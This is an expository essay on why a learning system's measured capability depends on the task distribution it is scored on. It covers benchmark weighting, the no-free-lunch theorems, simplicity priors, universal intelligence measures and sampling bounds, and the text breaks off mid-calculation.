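# Why the Measured Capability of a Learning System Depends on the Distribution of Tasks

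## What a capability claim says and what a task distribution is

Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from data, so researchers can't tell what a system will do well by reading its program. Instead, they test it on a set of problems and average its scores. The average depends on both the system and the problems, though people often cite it as a fact about the system alone, such as that a model is good at mathematics or that a training algorithm is general. Changing the problems, or only their proportions, can change a system's average and even reverse the ranking of two systems when neither has changed.

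The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI risks by a large group of experts, defines capabilities as the tasks something can perform, and how competently it can perform them, "in specific conditions". Everyday claims about capability usually leave out the conditions.

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, point out that nobody can test a claim of the form "M is able to do X" without first choosing a set of cases to try and a rule for what counts as success. In their example, a man named Kevin can supposedly tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Tests with Yuan dynasty vases support that claim only to the extent that the two kinds of vase are alike. The proportions of cases matter too. If a company will use a model mostly on reviews of romantic comedies, a good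 test of whether the model can tell praise from complaint contains a larger share of those reviews. Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and reliability can also only be judged over a range of cases.

### Tasks, families and distributions

A task is one problem with its own data or environment and its own scoring rule. Sorting photographs of cats from those of dogs is a task, and so is training a given neural network on a given dataset. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a task as an environment paired with a function that scores what happens in it. Because the scoring rule is part of the task, playing chess to win and playing chess to lose are different tasks, even though they use the same board.

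A task family is a group of tasks that share a structure, such as image classification or translation. A task distribution is a set of possible tasks with a weight for how often each one occurs. The target distribution is the task distribution that a capability claim is about.

Every benchmark defines a task distribution, though its users seldom think of it that way. AlgoPerf, a public benchmark for the algorithms that train neural networks, has nine tasks, or "workloads", which Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*. Each workload fixes a dataset, a model, a loss (the quantity that training reduces), a target score and a time limit. Image classification and speech recognition have two workloads each. Click prediction, MRI reconstruction, molecular property prediction, language modelling and translation have one each. An algorithm's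 score depends on the fraction of workloads on which it reaches the target fast enough. Every workload counts equally, so image classification carries two ninths of the weight and language modelling one ninth. Someone who trains only language models has a different target distribution, and may well need a different ranking of algorithms.

Distributions occur at two levels, which are easy to mix up. The cat-and-dog task has a distribution over examples, which determines which photographs turn up and how often. The second level is a distribution over tasks. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) defines both levels mathematically. Recognising Mary's face is one task, with a distribution over images and their correct labels. Recognising Tom's face, or anybody else's, is another task, and Baxter uses the term "environment" for the distribution that governs which of these tasks a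 learner meets.

Ordinary test data measure performance only at the lower level, on new examples of the same task. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the conditions under which the average error on test examples estimates the error on new ones. The test examples must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them, and they must be drawn independently from a single distribution. Even then, two ways of splitting the same fraud-detection data can favour different methods. The estimate also doesn't apply to other tasks, as Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) illustrate with the cats and dogs in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. If a tenth of the photographs are set aside for testing, a good result on them shows that the classifier did more than memorise the rest. It doesn't show whether the same learner could tell cats from horses, which would require testing on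 more tasks.

### The score as an average

Write s(A, T) for the score of system A on task T, and P for a task distribution. What a benchmark measures is then

S(A; P) = the mean of s(A, T) for tasks T drawn from P.

With a finite list of tasks, this means multiplying each score by the task's weight and adding the results. The claim "A is capable" is incomplete because it leaves out P, just as "Leeds is 200 miles away" is incomplete without a starting point. Majumdar adds a budget to the formula, covering computation, memory, time, examples and calls to outside tools, because a system with ten times the computing time may score differently. A fair comparison uses the same budget and the same P for each system.

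Some recent work defines capability explicitly. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) study whether adding a fixed vector to a language model's internal activations can give it a skill from another model, without further training. To judge whether the skill has transferred, they define a capability by a distribution of queries, a distribution of prompts (the instructions and examples that accompany a query), a metric and a threshold. A model has the capability if the average of the metric stays significantly above the threshold, even under small rewordings.

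In one experiment, researchers transferred a vector for step-by-step reasoning to the model Qwen1.5-7B from a larger model in the same family. Its accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 8.0% to 20.1%. If the ability to do mathematics means scoring at least 15% on MATH, the model gained that ability. With a threshold of 25%, it lacked the ability both before and after, and with a threshold of 5%, it had the ability all along. An easier set of problems would presumably change both accuracies.

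Changing only the weights in P can change which of two methods scores higher. Suppose method A scores 90% on every task in family X and 50% on every task in family Y, while method B scores 75% on all of them. Let w be the share of X in P. Then S(A; P) = 90w + 50(1 − w) = 50 + 40w, and S(B; P) = 75 for any w. A scores higher than B only if 50 + 40w > 75, so X must have more than 62.5% of the weight.

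| Share of family X | Average of A | Average of B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 75% | A |
| 80% | 82% | 75% | A |
| 62.5% | 75% | 75% | tie |
| 50% | 70% | 75% | B |
| 0% | 50% | 75% | B |

A benchmark with equal numbers of tasks from X and Y looks neutral, and it settles the matter for B.

The mean is also only one way to summarize performance across tasks. Majumdar's alternative is the level that a system reaches on at least a given share of tasks, say 90%. With X at 80% of the weight, A has the higher mean, 82 compared with 75 for B. But a fifth of the tasks are from Y, so the level that A reaches on at least 90% of tasks is just 50, compared with 75 for B.

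Majumdar is mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system at or above human level on all or nearly all cognitive tasks. One of the paper's theorems states that a system can count as AGI under one task distribution and fail under another. If one distribution puts all its weight on a task the system does well, and another puts all its weight on a task it does badly, then a pass mark between the two scores makes the system pass under the first and fail under the second. The proof is correct but a little weak as an argument about real benchmarks, since nobody proposes one that consists of a single task on which the system does badly.

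A tiny change to P can destroy generality only when the system barely meets the definition, so the further claim that arbitrarily small changes can do this is too strong. Majumdar's construction moves some weight onto a task that the system fails, and the proof requires that weight to exceed the share of failures the definition tolerates. If the definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks and the system fails on 2%, more than three percentage points of weight must move onto failures before the system no longer counts as general.

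Majumdar shows why, for a finite set of tasks, we can't avoid naming P by requiring a high score under every distribution. One of those distributions puts all its weight on the system's worst task, so the requirement depends only on the score for that task.

### Learning methods and their assumptions

The A in the formula can be a trained model or a learning method, which is a procedure that turns data or experience into a trained model. Baxter treats a learner as a map that takes a training set and returns a function from inputs to outputs. A classifier for cats and dogs is a trained model, and its score doesn't show how well the procedure that produced it would do on horses, molecules or speech.

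Infinitely many curves pass through any ten data points, so a learning method needs assumptions beyond the data to choose among them. These assumptions are called its inductive bias. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined the idea in 1980 and, as *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) recounts, proved that a learner without inductive bias can do no better than memorise.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives the simple example of fitting a polynomial with many terms while penalising the coefficients of higher powers more heavily. If the data lie on a straight line, many settings of the coefficients fit them perfectly, and the penalty selects the line. Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, have a stricter bias. They apply the same small filter at every position, a design based on the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever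 it appears.

Wilson prefers soft penalties to hard restrictions and has some evidence for them. On three regression problems of varying complexity, a penalised 15th-order polynomial did as well as or better than both a 2nd-order one and an unpenalised 15th-order one, at every size of training set. So one bias can suit a fair range of tasks, but it is still a bias, and the three problems are still a task distribution. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues that every learning method has restrictive assumptions (a theorem even rules out a method that does best everywhere), so one should work out which kinds of data they suit.

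Most methods also have hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training starts, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's weights. Good values can differ from task to task, so users often search for them on each task separately. The tuning budget is the number of trials or amount of compute they may use for this search. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which introduced AlgoPerf, has separate rules for external tuning and self-tuning. Under external tuning, the organisers try several settings on each workload and count only the fastest. Under self-tuning, the algorithm must have no hyperparameters or set them itself during the timed run. The two scores measure different things, because external tuning adapts the method to each workload before it is scored.

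In meta-training, developers run a learning method on many tasks and adjust it so that it learns new tasks better. In Hoppmann and Scholz's scheme, they draw a task, let the learner adapt to it from a few examples, measure the remaining error on fresh examples, and change the learner's starting knowledge to reduce that error. They then repeat these steps with the next task. The final test uses entire tasks that were left out of meta-training.

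Baxter describes an early experiment of this sort, in which a system learned a measure of similarity from 400 Japanese characters and then used it, unchanged, to learn 2,600 others. The new tasks came from the same family as the training tasks, and Baxter's guarantees likewise cover only new tasks drawn from the environment that supplied the training tasks. The choice of tasks therefore matters both in building a meta-trained method and in scoring it.

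Large language models can adapt to a new task without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. For example, a model given a few sentences with made-up labels will often label the next sentence correctly. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) notes that this works even for some patterns absent from the training data, and that the mechanism remains largely unknown. A common interpretation, which *When Context Sticks* (2026) traces to the work on OpenAI's GPT-3, is that ordinary training acts as meta-training. In this view, training is an outer loop over a broad mix of tasks, and adaptation to the examples in the input is an inner loop. If that is right, a trained language model is itself a learning method, and its inductive bias comes in large part from the mix of tasks in its training text.

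### When the tasks in use differ from the tasks in the test

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution on which developers built or tested a system and the one on which people use it. It can occur within a single task, as in covariate shift, where the system receives different inputs but each input keeps its correct output. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives the example of a neural network that controls traffic lights based on the number of vehicles in each lane. When traffic volume changes, the network receives counts unlike those in its training data.

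The relation between input and output can also change, which researchers call concept shift. The same counts at the same junction may now be followed by very different traffic over the next few minutes. Old data are then misleading, though they would still be valid if only the inputs had shifted.

The proportions of a mix can also change while the groups in it stay the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines this for labels as prior probability shift, in which the frequencies of classes change but the examples within each class look the same as before. An example would be a disease that becomes more common without changing its symptoms. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the general form, a weighted sum of groups in which only the weights change. When the groups are task families, this is the change from 80% to 50% in the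 table above, where A loses its lead although its score on every task stays the same.

Finally, tasks can grow in scale or length. Researchers often compare optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training, on runs much shorter than the ones they ultimately care about. Kasimbeg and colleagues cite a comparison by Wen and colleagues (2026) on language models of fixed architecture, in which Muon excelled on the shorter runs but SOAP and Kron overtook it on longer ones. Anyone who relied on the shorter runs to choose an optimizer for a long run would have chosen the wrong one.

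## Why no learning method is best on every distribution of tasks

The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learning method does best on every task. If one did, it would have the highest average under any weighting of the tasks, and nobody would need to name P when comparing methods. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) gives the best-known version for supervised learning, in which a method receives examples with their correct labels and must label new ones.

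### The theorem and a small proof

A target function assigns a correct label, 0 or 1, to every input in a finite set, and each target function is a separate task. The learner sees the correct labels of some inputs, the training set, and predicts the rest. In Wolpert's theorem, every target function has the same weight, only errors on inputs outside the training set count, and all of these errors count equally. Under these conditions, every learner has an average error of exactly 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

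Three inputs, a, b and c, are enough to show why. They have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible labelings, which we can write as 000, 001 and so on. Suppose the learner sees that a and b both have the label 0. Only 000 and 001 fit these data, so any prediction for c is right under one and wrong under the other. The two labelings have equal weight, so the learner's average accuracy on c is 50%. The same is true for every other pair of labels for a and b, because each leaves one labeling with c = 0 and one with c = 1. The average over all eight labelings is therefore also 50%. The proof does not depend on how the learner arrives at its prediction, so it covers a neural network, a coin, and a rule that always predicts the opposite of what the data suggest.

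Having more unseen inputs doesn't raise the average accuracy. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine eight kinds of oatmeal, each hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. After someone has tasted six kinds, there are four possible labelings of the other two. Any pair of predictions gets both kinds right under one labeling, one kind right under two labelings, and neither right under the fourth, so the average accuracy across the four is again 50%.

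The result depends on leaving the training inputs out of the test. If all three inputs counted, a learner that memorised the labels of a and b would average 83%, and one that contradicted them would average 17%. In realistic problems, leaving out the training inputs makes little difference, because test inputs seldom repeat them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give an example with 40 yes-or-no features, where every combination is equally likely. With fewer than a million training examples, leaving out the seen inputs changes the expected error by less than about one in a million.

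Whether learners differ also depends on how errors are scored. In an earlier working paper, Wolpert notes that they do differ under other losses, such as squared error. Even though there is nothing to learn in the three-input case, a learner that predicts 0.5 for c has a squared error of 0.25 every time, while one that predicts 0 or 1 averages 0.5.

### Where an advantage comes from

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, expresses performance as an inner product of two lists of numbers. One list describes how the algorithm behaves on each target function, and the other is P. This inner product is the weighted average S(A; P), and Wolpert calls a method that does well "aligned" with P. Under equal weights, the total is the same for every method, so any advantage on some functions is offset by an equal disadvantage on others. *Statistical Learning Theory*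 (2008) illustrates this with a graph of performance across all distributions, in which the area under the curve is the same for every classifier.

The weights determine which of two learners does better in the three-input case. If a and b have the same label, the "repeater" predicts that label for c and the "contrarian" predicts the opposite. If their labels differ, both learners predict 0.

| Weights on the eight labelings | Repeater is right | Contrarian is right |
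|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| 35% each on 000 and 111, 5% on each of the others | 80% | 20% |
| 5% each on 000 and 111, 15% on each of the others | 40% | 60% |
| 50% each on 000 and 001, none on the others | 50% | 50% |

The distribution in the last row is far from uniform, yet neither learner gains anything from it. To justify a particular method, one therefore has to show not only that the real world isn't uniform, which is a common reason for dismissing the theorem, but also that it departs from uniformity in the direction the method assumes.

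Wolpert applies the theorem to cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between learning methods. A researcher holds back part of the training data, trains each method on the rest, and picks the one that does best on the part held back. Anti-cross-validation picks the one that does worst. By the theorem, each procedure beats the other on "as many" target functions, if we weight the wins by their size. Wolpert doesn't recommend anti-cross-validation, and admits that functions on which it wins are hard to produce. He uses the example to show that preferring cross-validation relies on an assumption about P that nobody has managed to write down.

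Some methods can still be better than others on the tasks people actually have. All methods tie when every target function has equal weight, because the unseen labels are then random and the training data contain no information about them. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that under a uniform weighting, a sky that has been blue for a thousand years is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. By 2020 Wolpert was describing the uniform distribution as a tool for proofs and explicitly not advocating it.

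Sterkenburg and Grünwald recount that in 1996 Wolpert had gone further and put the burden of proof on anyone who uses a particular algorithm. He argued that as many weightings of the target functions favour algorithm A as favour algorithm B, so the uniform weighting is the average case. Sterkenburg and Grünwald rightly object that this only moves the problem up a level, because counting all weightings equally is itself a uniform weighting and needs as much justification as the original one.

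They still accept a weaker statement that doesn't depend on how tasks are weighted. For any learner that takes only data as input, there is a task on which it does badly and some other learner does well. In the three-input case, a learner that predicts 0 for c after seeing 0 and 0 fails on 001, where the contrarian succeeds. So no method is best on every distribution, because a distribution can put all its weight on that task.

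### Simplicity as a bias for all purposes

Lattimore and Hutter accept that a learner needs a bias, but argue that one bias, a preference for simple explanations, is enough for every interesting problem. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string on a fixed reference computer. A string of a million ones has a short description, while a record of a million coin tosses probably has none much shorter than itself.

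Lattimore and Hutter replace equal weights with the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to functions that short programs can compute. They prove that, with these weights, some algorithm has an average error below 50%. The algorithm in the proof is much like the repeater. If every label in the training set is 1, it predicts 1 for the remaining inputs. The function that is 1 everywhere is so simple that its weight stays above a fixed level however many inputs there are, while the weight of functions that match it on the training set but differ afterwards shrinks towards zero. Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak". It applies to a fixed number of unseen inputs in a very large set, and the improvement over random guessing may be tiny.

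They also study an algorithm that picks the simplest function consistent with the training data. Suppose the inputs are the sixteen strings of four bits, and the correct label is the first bit. If the training set consists of the eight strings that start with 0, the simplest consistent function is probably "always 0", and the algorithm gets every test input wrong. If coin tosses decide which strings are in the training set, the algorithm very likely finds the right rule. So a simple task and a bias towards simplicity don't guarantee success unless the training data are broad enough. The algorithm is also an ideal, because it measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which no computer can calculate exactly.

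Wolpert replies that such arguments assume a particular prior and then show that some algorithms do better under it. That is correct, though Lattimore and Hutter are open about the assumption. They regard problems without structure as no more interesting than predicting coin flips. Whether the assumption suits the tasks people care about is an empirical question.

### Evidence that real data are simple

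Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tried to answer it by compressing real datasets. A classifier that gives a probability for each label also provides a way to store the labels, with short codes for labels it considers likely and long codes for the rest. Anyone who wants to recover the labels from the inputs needs these codes and the classifier itself. Per example, the cost is roughly

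bits per label ≤ average code length + (size of the compressed classifier) / n,

where n is the number of examples. As n grows, the second term shrinks. If the classifier predicts better than chance, the total eventually falls below the cost of storing the labels directly. Random labels almost never allow this, and Goldblum and colleagues turn that fact into a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. With uniformly random labels and enough examples, no classifier of limited size does appreciably better than chance.

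Ordinary neural networks compressed the real labels of most of the tables tested to well below their direct size. Convolutional networks did the same for the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs. These results rule out, with very high confidence, a uniform distribution as the source of the labels.

In another experiment, they trained networks designed for vision on tables of data about subjects such as clicks on advertisements and airline delays. Each column became one pixel of an image, so neighbouring pixels had no particular relation to each other, contrary to what a convolutional network assumes. The networks still predicted well on new rows. The researchers also calculated an upper bound on the error from how far each trained network could be compressed, and the bound was close to the measured error. They conclude that a general preference for simple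 solutions explains almost all of the networks' success on these tables.

Language models have a similar bias towards simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues built number sequences from small formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. OpenAI's GPT-3 models assigned exponentially lower probability to a sequence as the length of its shortest formula increased. The bias was stronger in the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters, than in much smaller models. Part of this bias exists before training. When the researchers generated binary sequences of length 10 from GPT-2 with random weights, repetitive sequences were exponentially more common than complex ones.

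This is good evidence against the uniform weighting, but ruling out that weighting doesn't settle which method to use. Someone choosing between a convolutional network and a method designed for tables to predict airline delays already knows that the delays aren't purely random, and wants to know which method predicts them better. Two methods can both prefer simple functions and still rank differently on different data. For example, Goldblum and colleagues report that GoogLeNet, a small image network, did better than the larger ViT-B/16 on the CIFAR datasets but worse on the much bigger ImageNet.

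To address this, they averaged the outputs of the two networks and added a penalty for relying on ViT-B/16, so that the combination used the larger network only as much as it needed to fit the data. The combination did well on both small and large datasets. They also calculated that if a person chose among 100 million models by their scores on 20,000 held-out examples, then with 99% probability the chosen model's error on new examples would be within 3.4 percentage points of its held-out error. So a single automatic procedure can handle many kinds of problems, contrary to the common view that the theorems require people to pick a method by hand for each one.

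Goldblum and colleagues want to keep the no-free-lunch theorems out of discussions about inductive bias entirely. That seems fair for the uniform version, but the weaker statement is harder to dismiss, and their own account of the limits of transformers, the design behind most language models, is an example of it. A standard transformer spends a bounded amount of computation on each input, so it can't carry out many short algorithms that would generalise well, and it fails on some simple problems with a recursive structure. The solutions a transformer finds easily are therefore not the same as those with short programs, and a task can have low Kolmogorov complexity and still suit a transformer badly.

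### Justifying a method relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend ordinary learning methods without making any claim about the world as a whole. The theorems treat a learner as a function of the data alone, but many standard methods also take a model supplied by the user. This model may be a set of candidate classifiers or, in Bayesian learning, a prior over probability distributions. The bias is in the model, and the user can choose a different model for every problem. One can reasonably demand that the method do about as well as the given model allows.

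For empirical risk minimisation, a basic method, this is provable. The method picks the classifier in a set F that makes the fewest errors on n training examples. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, then whatever that distribution is,

expected error ≤ error of the best classifier in F + √(ln|F| / 2n),

where |F| is the number of classifiers in the set. With 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 examples, the last term is 1.9 percentage points. With a million classifiers it is still only 2.6 points. The reverse method, which picks the classifier with the most training errors, comes equally close to the worst classifier in F. Cross-validation has a similar guarantee relative to the methods it chooses between, and anti-cross-validation tends towards the worst of them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore reject the claim that the sensible and the perverse procedures are equally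 unjustified.

The guarantee is consistent with Wolpert's theorem, even though it holds for every distribution and the theorem gives both procedures an average error of 50%. An appendix to the paper shows why. When F is small relative to the number of examples and few test inputs repeat training inputs, both results can hold only if the best and the worst classifiers in F have errors close to 50% under the uniform weighting. The method still finds nearly the best classifier in F, but under that weighting even the best does about as well as random guessing.

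The guarantee doesn't help anyone choose F. If F is unsuitable, the method finds the best of a bad set, and the same method might do far better with a different F. The guarantee also covers only new examples of the same task. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that the choice of model needs its own justification, which rests on further assumptions that need justifying in turn, leading back to the old philosophical problem of how past experience can justify any prediction. But they think it more realistic to defend a particular assumption for a particular problem than to look for one assumption that justifies all learning.

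They also admit that their account fits neural networks less well. A large network can represent almost any continuous function, so we learn little about its bias from the set of functions it can represent. Much of the bias comes from the training algorithm, which tends to find particular, fairly simple solutions among the many that fit the data perfectly. Because the method is so hard to separate from the model, it is hard to specify what the method's success is relative to.

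### A universal score and its reference machine

If simplicity is a reasonable basis for weighting tasks, one could try to use it to define a score for intelligence in general. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, did so. In their scheme, an agent takes actions in an environment, which returns observations and rewards. The total reward in any environment is at most 1. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

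Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every computable environment μ, V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ. Each additional bit in that program halves the environment's weight.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low on this measure because it does superbly in one fairly complex environment with a small weight and fails in the simple ones that make up most of the total. Legg and Hutter compare it with an elementary learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after which observations, usually takes the best one, and acts at random a tenth of the time. That learner scores higher than Deep Blue because it earns some reward in almost every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that the no-free-lunch theorems don't apply, since the measure doesn't weight environments uniformly.

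The reply is correct, and it implies that the measure has the same form as S(A; P), with 2^(−K(μ)) as the weights, so a "universal" score still contains a task distribution. That distribution depends on the reference machine, the abstract computer on which we measure program length. Suppose environment X takes 10 bits to describe on one machine and Y takes 14, so that X has 16 times the weight of Y. On another machine, the lengths may be reversed. If one agent succeeds only in X and another only in Y, switching to that machine reverses their ranking.

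Legg and Hutter knew that the relative intelligence of agents can change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. The invariance theorem partly reassured them, because it limits the change in K from switching machines to a constant, the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. But a constant of 10 bits can multiply or divide a weight by about 1,000, and one of 100 bits by about 10^30.

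Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this can go badly wrong. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected reward under simplicity weights. By definition, AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence if the agent and the measure use the same reference machine.

Their main construction starts from any computable rule for acting, such as "do nothing". They define an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the rule, and gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment a very large weight. With that machine, AIXI obeys the rule for as long as it expects more than a small amount of future reward from doing so. It can't correct the mistake through experience, because it never tries the action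 that would reveal it. If the rule predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI keeps getting a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing.

An AIXI built on such a machine can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value when the measure uses the ordinary machine. We can also keep AIXI the same and change the measure. Suppose 99.9% of the weight goes to an environment that gives zero reward forever after AIXI's usual first action and full reward forever after any other. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter prove that any computable way of acting, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if we choose the measure's machine to suit it.

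Leike and Hutter describe their machines as unnatural. One response is to allow only natural machines, but nobody had found a satisfactory definition of one. One proposal is to require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can simulate each other with short programs. By Leike and Hutter's figures, this may not exclude much. A machine that makes AIXI follow a rule whenever AIXI expects a future reward above 0.001 can simulate the standard machine with only about 10 extra bits. To simulate that machine, the standard machine needs a description of the rule, which is short if the rule is "do nothing". Someone would also still have to choose the standard machine.

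These worst cases don't show that rankings vary much between the simple machines a researcher would likely choose, and there was little evidence either way. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the definition into a practical test by sampling random programs from a simple reference machine. They called the dependence on this machine perhaps the "most worrying potential problem" with the measure. Their results stayed qualitatively the same when they made minor changes to the machine, but they had tried no other and describe it as a single data point.

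## What a score on sampled tasks allows one to conclude about other tasks

A researcher can test a system on only some of the tasks in P, and the tasks it is used for may follow a different distribution, Q. A claim about Q based on a test score therefore requires two inferences, first from the tested tasks to the average over P, and then from that average to the average over Q. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that each inference needs its own evidence. If a model does well on legal questions that come with the relevant text, that is good evidence about further questions of the same kind, but much weaker evidence about requests where the model has to find the current law. Adding more questions with the text supplied strengthens only the first conclusion.

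### From the tested tasks to their distribution

If the tested tasks are n independent random draws from P, and every score lies between 0 and 1, then Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of the sample mean:

Pr(|sample mean − S(A; P)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n), or about 1.36/√n. So with 95% confidence, 200 tasks estimate the mean to within about 0.10, and 8 tasks only to within about 0.48. A system that averages 0.50 on 8 tasks could have a true mean anywhere from 0.02 to 0.98. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

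The inequality holds however much scores vary, so it is conservative. For pass-or-fail scores near 50%, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of 0.07 with 200 tasks. But the tasks must be independent, and tasks from the same family often have similar scores.

In the formula, n is the number of tasks, not the number of examples. In Baxter's model, the learner receives n tasks from the environment and m examples of each. A million photographs for each of eight tasks would give eight very precise scores, but n would still be eight.

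Baxter's main theorem concerns a harder problem, in which the learner uses the sampled tasks to choose its own bias, in the form of a set of candidate functions for future tasks. The chosen set may look good partly because it happens to suit the sampled tasks. Baxter proves that with enough tasks and enough examples of each, this effect is small. With probability 1 − δ, the average loss on new tasks is at most ε above the average on the sampled ones, whichever set the learner chooses. (The loss here is that of the best function in the set, which the learner still has to find.) The number of tasks must be at least

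n ≥ (256/ε²) · ln(8C/δ),

where C measures the variety of sets on offer. Even with C = 1, an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05 require about 130,000 tasks, while Hoeffding's inequality needs fewer than 200 for a single fixed system. Nobody would plan an experiment with Baxter's constants. The theorem is more useful for showing how the requirements scale, and in particular that related tasks can share information, so the examples needed per task may fall as the number of tasks rises.

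A system with a good average can also do terribly on some tasks. Baxter uses Markov's inequality to bound how common these tasks are. If the average loss is 0.05, at most 10% of tasks can have a loss of 0.5 or more.

Choosing among ready-made algorithms takes far fewer tasks. Gupta and Roughgarden (2015), in *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection*, study someone who draws problem instances independently from an unknown distribution, runs every algorithm on them and keeps the one with the best average. The number of instances that guarantees a nearly optimal choice grows in proportion to

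(H/ε)² · (d + ln(1/δ)),

where H is the largest possible cost and d measures the variety of the algorithms. For a finite list, d is at most the base-2 logarithm of its length.

The margin grows slowly with the number of algorithms compared, as in the guarantee for empirical risk minimisation. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to k algorithms at once widens it to √(ln(40k) / 2n). With 200 tasks, the margin is 0.10 for one algorithm, 0.12 for seven and 0.16 for a thousand. The algorithm with the best sample average then has a true average within twice the margin of the best true average.

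Gupta and Roughgarden extend the result to some infinite families, including the step size of gradient descent, which minimises a function by repeatedly moving downhill. Ignoring logarithmic factors, about H³/ε² sampled problems are enough to find a step size with which gradient descent needs, on average, at most 1 + ε more steps than with the best one, where H is now the largest possible number of steps. They assume that every function is smooth and convex, that starting points lie within a known distance of the minimum, and that each step reduces this distance by at least a fixed fraction. The loss of a neural network generally isn't convex, so the guarantee, which they call a "baby step", doesn't cover tuning its learning rate.

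One of Gupta and Roughgarden's examples is a US auction of broadcasting licences, which the government expected to raise more than $20 billion. The auction's designers chose a rule for ordering the stations by trial and error on synthetic instances that they thought were representative. Gupta and Roughgarden's results support this kind of search when the candidate rules are simple enough, but only for the distribution that produced the synthetic instances.

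### Benchmarks are seldom random samples

These bounds require random draws, and most benchmarks don't have them. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed language-model benchmarks and found that 27.0% used convenience sampling and only 17.1% used random or stratified sampling for at least part of their data. One of its examples is a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The questions use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so they are a poor sample of problems with arbitrary numbers. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) similarly criticizes supposedly general benchmarks because their tasks seem to be whatever the developers had available.

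Hand-picking can be sensible when a test is expensive. *AutoDataBench* (2026) chose eight tasks from each of three suites and spread them across subjects, after excluding tasks that the researchers' machine couldn't run, such as one that needed a graphics processor. This keeps the eight tasks from all being of the same kind, but the formula behind the already wide margin of 0.48 doesn't apply to hand-picked tasks, so the error may be smaller or larger than that.

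A random sample represents only the pool it was drawn from. *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026), which compares programs that decide which language model handles a request, describes the pool and selection method for each of its four benchmarks. For one, the researchers drew 60 prompts at random from 36,497, which gives a margin of about 0.18 for scores between 0 and 1. For WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on websites, they could host only two of the sites. That left 367 tasks, from which they took the first ones in a fixed order. A conclusion about all 812 tasks would need an argument that the other sites are similar.

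Sampling error is large enough to matter even when examples are drawn at random. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) drew 1,000 test sets of 100 examples each from the same pool, and on two kinds of visual question the ranking of models could change completely from one set to another. The examples compared were all of the same kind, so this variation is within a task. It is less surprising than the title suggests, because many of the accuracies were between 30% and 60%, where the standard error with 100 questions is about five percentage points.

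### From one distribution to another

Now suppose that we know S(A; P) exactly and want S(A; Q). Let p(T) and q(T) be the weights of task T under the two distributions. Then

S(A; Q) − S(A; P) = Σ (q(T) − p(T)) · s(A, T).

Tasks that are more common under Q can add at most their extra weight to this sum, because no score exceeds 1. Tasks that are less common under Q add nothing or subtract something, because no score is below 0. The total extra weight is the total variation distance between the distributions, TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |q(T) − p(T)|. The same argument works in the other direction, so

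|S(A; Q) − S(A; P)| ≤ TV(P, Q).

Without further information, no better bound is possible, because a system that scores 1 on every task more common under Q and 0 on all others reaches this one exactly.

Suppose a system averages 0.90 on the benchmark, and 30% of the target tasks come from a family that the benchmark lacks. The other 70% follow the benchmark's distribution. If u is the system's average on the unseen family, then

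S(A; Q) = 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3u = 0.63 + 0.3u.

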